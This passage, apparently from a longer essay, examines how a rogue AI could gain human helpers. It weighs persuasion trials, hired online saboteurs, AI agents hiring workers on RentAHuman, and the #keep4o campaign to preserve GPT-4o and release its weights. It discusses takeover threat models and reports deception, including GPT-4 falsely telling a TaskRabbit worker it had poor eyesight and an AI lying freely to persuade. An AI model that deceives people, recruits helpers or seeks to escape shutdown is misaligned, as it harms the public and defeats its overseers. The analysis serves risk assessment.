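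In the first three experiments, each participant answered three questions about a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. The participant then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without learning whether it was a person or an AI, and answered the same questions again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Subtracting the control group's change removes the small drift that can occur between two surveys even when nobody argues.

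One percentage point (pp) is one point on the 0–100 scale, averaged over everyone in a group. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 pp relative to the control conversation, so a group that would otherwise have averaged 50 afterwards would have averaged about 64. Many small shifts can produce the same average, so this does not mean that 14 per cent of people changed sides.

AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than laypeople, 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. In the first two experiments, no individual human did better than AI. The researchers then gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what it would have written at important moments. After coaching, the debaters trailed AI by 4.1 points, down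 from 6.0 in the first experiment.

AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers delayed its replies and told it to write less. Normally it sent messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to send 54 words. The models did not keep exactly to a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next limit was (E − pM) / (1 − p). With a target of 51 words, a model that had averaged 60 by the halfway point would get a limit of 42. These constraints reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 percentage points, leaving it tied with the coached debaters.

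The most likely reason is that a fast writer can fit in more arguments. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could detect no difference between human and AI persuaders. The explanation is uncertain because they did not vary the number of claims separately from speed and length, but the number of claims predicted the results better than word count did.

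If this is right, AI won by giving people more reasons, and there is no sign that it had learned what to say to control a particular person. Unfortunately, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A rogue AI could therefore lie freely with little consequence, at least until somebody corrected it.

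### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment measured what people did by letting them donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they knew the cause well. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

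In this experiment, one percentage point (pp) equals one penny per person. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence above the control group's, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, up from nearly three times in the first version of the paper. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

Five of the same researchers had already found, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, the size of an effect on opinions did not predict the size of the effect on behaviour. Conversations packed with information worked best on opinions but were less effective at getting people to act, so an AI that was good at changing opinions would not necessarily be good at getting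 people to help it.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team followed up with the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

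*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found an effect that seemed more durable, with 36 to 42 per cent of it remaining after a month. Both results are consistent with an effect that shrinks for months until only a small part remains. An insurgency typically lasts for years, so an AI that relied on argument would have to keep talking to its supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

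### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

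Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, these shifts would be 0.85 points and 9 points. Velez and colleagues also converted the shifts into changes in the share of people choosing one of two options, which came to 1 and 21 percentage points. Because these figures describe a share of people, the 21 is not directly comparable with the 13.9 pp in the British trial.

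*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people "receive" a message and whether they then "accept" it. In the open conversation, the researchers made sure people received the message by assigning them to take part. The covert chatbot had to wait until a user mentioned the policy, and someone who wants help with a recipe or a spreadsheet may not do so for weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

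That is a good explanation, but the trial could not separate it from another one. The covert chatbot differed from the open one in how often it could argue, but it also had to hide its purpose, which may have weakened its arguments. A rogue AI working secretly through a popular chatbot would face both problems. If it raised its cause more often or argued harder, more users would notice.

An AI could instead start the conversation itself, as political campaigns do, but under a false name. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News report, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), on a campaign that used AI to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies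 and 170 to 340 long exchanges. That is too few to be much use to a candidate who needs half the vote, but even 170 is more than the number of fighters Guevara ever had. However, these voters had only agreed to chat, and an AI sending millions of messages would give phone companies and platforms many chances to block it.

### When people know what the AI wants

Once the authorities had publicly identified a rogue AI, people who knew they were talking to it would also know that it wanted something from them. Several trials in 2026 tested how much such knowledge protects people. Just knowing that the persuader is an AI does not seem to help, and may make people easier to persuade.

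*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. However, they had no strong reason to resist persuasion on such a trivial subject.

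*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) distinguished knowing that a persuader is an AI from knowing its goal. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

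Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI notice, a negligible difference. At least 98 per cent of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI, so the notice added almost no information. In the group that saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These people argued back more, rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. An organisation that secretly worked for a rogue AI would therefore risk both becoming less persuasive and facing public support for punishing it if somebody exposed it.

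A warning can make people more careful even if they do not see the AI's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned Americans that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate them, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced how much the AI changed political opinions by 48 per cent, give or take about 11 percentage points. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so a government could use it without turning people against ordinary chatbots.

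Suspicion of the source also helps people resist persuasion. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct mistaken beliefs about economic policy. A short warning that the AI was biased against the participant's own party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. The warned participants were resisting accurate information, which shows that a warning can do harm when the AI is right.

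*Just the Facts* (2026) found a different result when an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them openly that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. The effect was clearly smaller only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Orchinik and Rand had expected that warnings might work differently on factual beliefs. Someone who hears strong evidence against a factual claim can accept it while distrusting the speaker, but a dispute over housing has reasonable arguments on both sides, and a warning reminds people to look for the ones the AI left out.

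A rogue AI asking for help would be trying to persuade people on a disputed question, namely whose side to take. It would probably lose more than half its persuasive effect, because people in these trials learned only that a chatbot had an agenda, not that it had escaped its developers and might be dangerous. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas many people who knew an AI was rogue would presumably refuse to talk to it at all.

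### A million more persuaders

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and then joined the AI company Anthropic, doubts that an AI could gain much by persuading strangers. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), he argued that a million more scientists would make a field progress much faster, but that a million more experts trying to persuade people of something would achieve very little.

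Karnofsky's evidence came from politics. Campaigns spend enormous sums trying to move votes from one candidate to another, yet researchers rarely find large effects, and the advice that works is as simple as stressing issues on which voters already agree with the candidate. Karnofsky knew of studies in which AI had changed people's stated views a great deal. He thought these studies mostly covered subjects people had not considered and were not acting on, and that changing behaviour was much harder. He did worry that AI companions could gain allies through relationships.

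Karnofsky said that if he was wrong, tests by the political scientist Joshua Kalla would probably give an early warning. Kalla has since co-authored evidence both for and against Karnofsky's view. In March 2026 Chen, Kalla and Le, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The trial of covert argument followed eight months later and found an effect of about 1 percentage point.

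AI can also shift views that people have thought about. A study in *Nature*, described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, had likely Trump voters talk for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump, and that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. These are shifts in stated preference, not votes, and they are much smaller than the shifts on British policy proposals, as Karnofsky would have expected.

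He underestimated how far AI could change behaviour. The petition and donation results are not tiny, though signing a petition or giving away part of a new bonus is far easier than changing a long-held loyalty.

Real-world evidence favours Karnofsky. Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms and found none. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the at least $187 million that campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a poor test of whether AI can persuade people in conversation, because most of the money went on advertisements that viewers couldn't reply to, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT and attracted almost no real audience, but his figures come from OpenAI's first report, published in 2024, when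 models were weaker. His reply-rate figure is better evidence, since it shows how few people will talk to an AI that contacts them.

On these results, Karnofsky was too sceptical about how well an AI can persuade someone who is listening, but probably right that adding persuaders does little to move a whole electorate. An insurgency has a different problem from a candidate, though. Lawrence thought that 2 per cent of the population was enough for the active force, so an AI would not have to persuade everyone it approached. Nearly all the trials report averages, which are little help in judging whether a few people were persuaded strongly enough to do something difficult.

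### From a changed opinion to risky help

People in these trials risked very little. They could give away at most a pound, which they had just received from the researchers, and none had to hide anything or risk arrest. A rogue AI would need people to house computers, move goods or mislead investigators, perhaps for years and at the risk of prison. Nguyen Van Cu took a greater risk in Ai Ngai, but the Party had offered him land that he could keep only if it won, a stake in the outcome that an argument doesn't provide.

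An AI may also be better at creating doubt than commitment. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but had no detectable effect when the AI tried to strengthen those views. In the *Nature* study, however, voters became more attached to their preference after talking to a chatbot that shared it. Doubt might still be useful to a rogue AI, since Lawrence asked most people only to keep quiet. But one person who remains convinced that the AI is dangerous can report it, as a farmer's son and a labourer reported Guevara's band.

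An AI could also trick people into helping instead of persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who believes he is helping a charity may do more than someone who knows the truth, but he might stop or go to the police when he finds out.

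In the British trials AI competed with people who typed 54 words at a time, but a government facing a rogue AI could openly use its own AI systems to argue back. Officials could also ask platforms to block the rogue system's accounts or show users a warning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence may pass to whoever builds and controls the most persuasive systems, and in this conflict most of those systems would probably still belong to the AI's opponents.

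In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and the people it misled trusted AI more than those who had heard the truth did. But later corrections reversed the effect. The participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly after the AI had argued against the theory but changed little after it had argued for it. A rogue AI's converts might therefore do less to spread its message than people on the other side would to spread theirs.

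In those experiments, the researchers made sure that people heard the correction. A government would have to find a way to reach the rogue AI's supporters, some of whom might already distrust the government.

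## Payment: saboteurs hired online and people hired by AI agents

A rogue AI would not have to win people over if it could pay them to work for a cause they knew nothing about. Rhodesia paid Renamo's first fighters a salary, but it could also train and watch them in its own camps. An AI would have to hire people it could never meet. Russian intelligence services appear to have hired saboteurs this way in Europe since 2022, and courts and researchers have documented many of the results. Since February 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) have also been able to hire people through a website built for the purpose.

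### Sabotage for hire

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers. Intelligence officials told Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, that Moscow has replaced part of that network with outsiders hired online. Moscow denies this. If the officials are right, Russia's position was somewhat like a rogue AI's, with money and aims but few of its own people on the ground.

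The fullest count of the attacks comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents in Europe linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, or about three a month, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. The true number is probably higher, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely identify the perpetrators, so nobody knows how many Russia ordered.

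The researchers identified 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and money was their main motive. Only 26 had clear pro-Kremlin views, and most of those also accepted payment. The largest group had roots in former Soviet states; most of them were Ukrainians, and many were unemployed or in debt. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records, and 11 were under 18.

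Most people who travelled to another country for a job got a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often got several thousand, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Recruits often started with small tasks for very little money and moved on to bigger, better-paid ones.

GLOBSEC and ICCT's first count, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* (2025), covered 110 incidents, mostly arson and vandalism. The perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. This success rate of 81 per cent is probably too high, since someone who takes the money and does nothing may never be noticed. The work could also be poor. In September 2024 Russian military intelligence organised two arson attempts against a Lithuanian maker of military equipment for Ukraine. The second pair of men travelled from Spain and failed to set the equipment alight. The organisers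 also had to send someone else to assess the damage.

ICCT identified 172 people across 151 incidents but gives no total for arrests. About nine in ten of those people acted with at least one other person, so many participants probably remain unknown, even allowing for groups that struck several times.

### The warehouse in Leyton

On the night of 20 March 2024, three young men and a driver went to an industrial estate in Leyton, east London. One of them set fire to a warehouse from which firms sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine, while another filmed him. The fire did about £1.3 million of damage, and there were flats five metres from the wall.

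According to the judge's remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that the Russian state had taken over, gave the job to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester. Earl passed it to Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, Nii Kojo Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Of these five, only Earl knew at the time that the target was linked to Ukraine.

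Mensah was off work with an injured leg and said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the judge found no evidence that he ever received it. Wagner's people thought the arson was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee, and Reeves and Mensah spent weeks chasing Earl for money. Asmena, 19, was effectively homeless when Mensah recruited him.

ICCT lists Earl's group among the believers. The judge, who had heard the evidence at trial, thought Earl's main motive was greed and his support for Russia might have been role play. The judge's view is probably more reliable, which suggests that even ICCT's small number of believers is too high.

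Wagner's next assignment was against a Russian dissident in London. Earl planned attacks on his wine shop and restaurant and discussed kidnapping him. One of the people Earl approached, Ashton Evans, agreed to attack the shop for £25,000, but later told police he had only pretended to agree so that he could get a refund on some bad cocaine. The judge concluded that Evans had hoped to profit. An employer hiring from a distance would have trouble telling a willing recruit from someone who was pretending.

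Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and the three men who had gone to the warehouse with the driver were in custody by August. BBC News' *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reports that Earl got 17 years in prison plus six on extended licence. The judge gave Mensah ten years, Asmena eight, and Rose nine for the arson plus ten months for carrying a knife. Wagner did a lot of damage for little money without sending any Russians to Britain, but it lost everyone it hired there after one completed job.

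### A client nobody identified

In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian living in London, set fire to a car and to the entrances of two houses, all connected to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Members of Starmer's family were asleep in one of the houses. Lavrynovych took the job from someone he had never met, whom he had saved in his phone as "EL Money".

Prosecutors did not identify the person behind that name. The head of counter-terrorism policing in London said investigators had found no evidence of a link to Moscow, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian man found guilty of setting UK PM Starmer's property on fire* (2026). The case is therefore good evidence of what a stranger can pay people to do, though weak evidence about Russia. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the judge called Lavrynovych "easily bought" and found that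 he did not care who EL was, whom EL worked for or why EL wanted the fires. No one has shown that EL did anything only a human could do.

Lavrynovych was so short of money that he could not always feed himself properly. He wanted the promised £3,000 in cryptocurrency to pay for his father's medical treatment, CFJC Today reports. He also said he had gone through with the fires only because EL threatened him. When sentencing him, the judge did not mention threats and described him as eager for the cash.

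On the first job, Lavrynovych handed his phone to Petro Pochynok, whom a friend had found to help him, and asked him to film the burning car. Pochynok had not known what the job was. He filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran off. EL sent Lavrynovych back the next day for more footage, but the car had gone, and EL paid him nothing.

Counter-terrorism detectives arrested Lavrynovych and the friend, Stanislav Carpiuc, within a week of taking over the case, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson*. Lavrynovych was sentenced to seven years and Carpiuc, who was never promised more than £100, to two. The jury acquitted Pochynok.

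In the Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced for conspiracy to commit arson*, an officer says that arson ordered by anonymous accounts is a recurring trend and warns that people who accept such work will not get the promised money. The police have an obvious reason to say so, but both London cases support the warning. A client who often doesn't pay saves money in the short run, but would presumably find it harder to hire people once they heard about it.

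### RentAHuman

AI systems had hired people before 2026, though only in tests. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, safety testers had the model try to get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The model needed someone to solve a puzzle designed to keep software off a website, and falsely told the worker it had poor eyesight. A researcher had to carry out its instructions on the site.

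On RentAHuman, AI agents can post tasks, choose workers and pay them without such a go-between. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count.

Few of them seem to have found work there. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February. Requesters had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker as hired. Requesters can close a listing by hand, so more than two jobs may have been done, but the label "completed" is poor evidence that anyone worked or got paid.

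The site's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", its word for paid tasks, on the day Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listings. One listing can ask for hundreds of people, and the homepage figure matched the total number of workers sought across those listings. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* gives more than 11,000 job advertisements, which is probably also a count of workers sought.

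It is also hard to tell whether a person or an AI agent is behind a listing. In February, 99 of the 303 came through channels designed for software, but a person can write a program that posts jobs, and an agent can work under close human direction. Workers could not tell either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including all 99 that had used the software channels.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) used a larger snapshot, taken on 31 May. It contained 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Two competing sites were nearly empty. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the listings. After advertisements and other entries that were not tasks were removed, 779 listings remained, and 72 of these had a label naming an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 display names, and the labels do not show who designed or controlled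 the tasks.

Journalists looking into AI agents that hire people have found some small jobs and a lot of publicity. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Another agent offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that a WIRED journalist offered to work for $20 an hour, well below the default rate of $50, and received no offers. An investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit also undermined the claim that agents manage human workers on a large scale, according to a summary by the software company Artificial Studio (2026).

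There is better evidence that people are willing to work for AI agents than that AI agents are hiring them. The median listing in February offered $25 per worker and attracted 29 applications. Signing up is easy, and some people did it out of curiosity, but an AI with money would probably have no trouble finding applicants for ordinary errands. The applications do not show how many people would take an illegal or dangerous job.

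An employer who cannot see the work has to ask for evidence that somebody did it. Nearly half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's snapshot required action in the physical world, 37 per cent required a photograph and 31 per cent required proof of identity. Lavrynovych had to film the burning car for the same reason, and Mensah streamed the Leyton fire live to Earl. Such evidence shows that a worker did the job but not whether he told anyone about it, and a film of a crime can also help convict the person who made it.

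### Who answers for a hired helper

English law has long dealt with people who unknowingly carry out somebody else's crime, and calls them innocent agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of Saunders, who put poison in an apple and gave it to his wife. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

Responsibility in such a case falls on whoever planned the act. If the planner is an AI system, there is nobody to convict, because the law treats AI as property and does not recognise a guilty mind in it. Krook considers five scenarios: an agent that commits a crime nobody asked for, a user who orders one, a user who cannot be identified, a group of users, and a network of agents that give one another orders. For each, Krook asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person would be liable.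 Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for the user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

That count overstates the gap. Five of the nine are the AI itself, which cannot be guilty under present law, and a crime needs only one guilty person. Krook's scenarios are more worrying taken one at a time, because in four of the five nobody is certain to be liable. A rogue AI with no user behind it would resemble the first scenario, where the hired helper is the only person likely to be punished, and only if he knew enough.

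In the London cases, the men who knew they were burning something were convicted, even though they did not know whose cause they were serving. The jury in the Leyton trial cleared the driver of knowing involvement, and another jury cleared Pochynok, who had learned what the job was only when he saw the fire.

The Leyton judge also held that the arson had a terrorist connection, which increased the sentences even of the four men who had known nothing of its political purpose. The judge compared them to a burglar hired to steal a locked case, whose crime is more serious if the case turns out to hold medicine that a dying patient needs, even though he didn't know what was inside. The men's ignorance reduced the extra punishment but did not remove it. A separate rule about crimes for a foreign power does require the offender to know, or to have had good reason to know, whom he is working for.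 A rogue AI is not a foreign power, but a court might well treat arson committed for its political aims as terrorism. The arsonists could then get longer sentences even if they never learned that an AI had hired them.

Krook also expects the police to concentrate on hired helpers when they cannot find anyone else, as happened in the EL Money case. To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. This might make people more careful about anonymous jobs, but it would also punish some who had been deceived.

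No legal system recognises an AI as a person who can hire someone, JURIST points out, so a worker cheated by a rogue AI would have no employer to sue. This could also hurt the AI, because workers who understood it might demand payment in advance, and the AI could not sue them if they took the money and did nothing.

### After the job

The hired men had reasons to protect themselves but not the client. A helper with no stake in the outcome usually has more to gain by informing than by keeping quiet. When police stopped Carpiuc at Luton airport, he gave them a largely true account and said he had made a mistake. Reeves had boasted to a close friend about working for Wagner before his arrest. Mensah refused to answer questions and Evans got rid of his phone, but both were trying to avoid prison.

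These men could tell the police little about the people at the top. Carpiuc, for example, could not have revealed EL's identity if he did not know it. The same ignorance would protect a rogue AI that needed someone to set a single fire or make a single delivery. It would give less protection to an AI that needed someone to house its computers, because that person would know where they were.

Pay did produce some initiative. Mensah planned the Leyton attack himself and found two of the others, and Earl kept looking for new recruits, including a man who said he was a British soldier. They did so because more work meant more money, but the results did not always please the client. After the clumsy fire, Earl's contact insisted on approving the next one and knowing the time and place in advance. An employer who pays by the task has to know what to ask for, whereas Paulino, the young Bolivian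 peasant, warned Guevara about police spies whom Guevara had not known to look for.

Russia could also offer saboteurs a refuge, which a rogue AI could not. About half of the people in ICCT's data did not live in the country they attacked, and they left as soon as the job was over. The three Ukrainians who blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland in November 2025 went straight back to Belarus, Russia's ally. In several other cases, people whom Russia had convicted of crimes or wanted to arrest disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. Presumably Moscow had offered them their freedom. An AI could pay for a plane ticket, but it has no territory where saboteurs would be safe from the police, and it cannot drop criminal charges.

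Arrests did not stop Russia from finding new people. At least 12 more attacks or plots from the second half of 2025 and early 2026 have come to light, and ICCT concludes that the campaign has not eased. Europe has many people who need money, and a state can go on paying them. But Russia has had to buy most of this help one job at a time. In Long An, villagers who joined the Viet Cong made their neighbours more willing to join, whereas after the Leyton fire Reeves and Mensah were only hoping for another fee, as Weinstein's account of recruits who want quick rewards would predict.

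An AI that kept its accounts from being frozen might be able to afford wages for ordinary work. Fifty people, about as many as Guevara's band at its largest, would cost roughly $2 million a year if they worked full time at the WIRED reporter's $20 an hour. That comes to $20 million over the ten years a typical insurgency lasts. Dangerous work costs far more, since Mensah expected £20,000 for one night.

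A rogue AI would probably get the most from its money by paying for lawful work, such as deliveries, repairs or renting a building. The workers would not need courage or loyalty, and many would never ask who the customer was. The arrangement would be safe only until the authorities traced the customer and told the workers. Some might then carry on for the money, as Lavrynovych did, but others would do what Pochynok did when he saw the burning car.

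## Companionship: the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Holden Karnofsky doubted that an AI could gain much by arguing with strangers, but he took AI companions more seriously. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that people do things for a relationship that they would not do for an argument. He worried about what might happen if 1 or 10 per cent of the population became loyal to a companion. He also wanted someone to track, and perhaps discourage, bonds with AI that are intense enough to help it take over.

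Karnofsky gave the interview in late July 2025. Ten days after the last recording session, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users organised to get it back. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders, but the users' campaign is the clearest case so far of people acting together on behalf of an AI model. It lasted long enough to show what such people will do.

### Removed, restored and retired

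ChatGPT can run on different models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people liked its warm manner, though it could be excessive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found the next day that losing the old model was the biggest complaint in a long online discussion with OpenAI's staff. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o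 Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could use it again. OpenAI then restored it to the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

The dispute continued while the model was available. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who had paid to talk to GPT-4o about their troubles were therefore sometimes talking to a different model.

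On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that the complaints had shaped two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still reach an older version directly.

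This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In a case file published in May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) says the company never replied to the campaign. Late that month OpenAI retired two more old models, explaining in its *Model Release Notes* that few people used them.

### What the campaigners did

Most of them posted. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. The count understates the activity because it leaves out replies and deleted posts.

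They also signed petitions. The main one had 21,900 signatures just after the final retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. The petition site's topic page, *4o*, later showed 23,689 supporters. Among smaller petitions, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* showed 1,196 and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* showed 513.

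*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast in February, the host told him thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Campaigners posted videos of themselves in tears and sent handwritten letters to San Francisco. Volunteers gathered more than 1,300 testimonies and surveyed 645 users, then prepared the survey results for the justice departments of California and Delaware. They also asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI.

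Some users had already announced in August 2025 that they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. In a February 2026 press release, the #keep4o community threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" unless OpenAI restored the model, apologised, and released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people cancelled.

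Of the campaigners' demands, the release of the weights is the most relevant to the risk of a rogue AI. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it, and its developer can no longer switch it off. In guerrilla terms, the campaigners were asking for shelter for the model. Open release was also the main demand of a separate petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026). Yet of the posts in Wu's collection that contained any demand, only 3.5 per cent included one for long-term preservation or independent use. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some users were trying to build their own versions at home. They relied on OpenAI's developer channel, so the company could still cut them off.

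The campaign failed in February even though it was louder than in August, when it succeeded. Wu's daily counts peak around the final retirement. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had less to lose in February. In August it had just removed the default model without warning, which also annoyed people who had no special feeling for GPT-4o but whose work was disrupted. By February most of those people had moved to newer models. Bringing GPT-4o back had given OpenAI six months to separate the users who were attached to it from those who had only been inconvenienced.

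### From 800 million users to a few thousand

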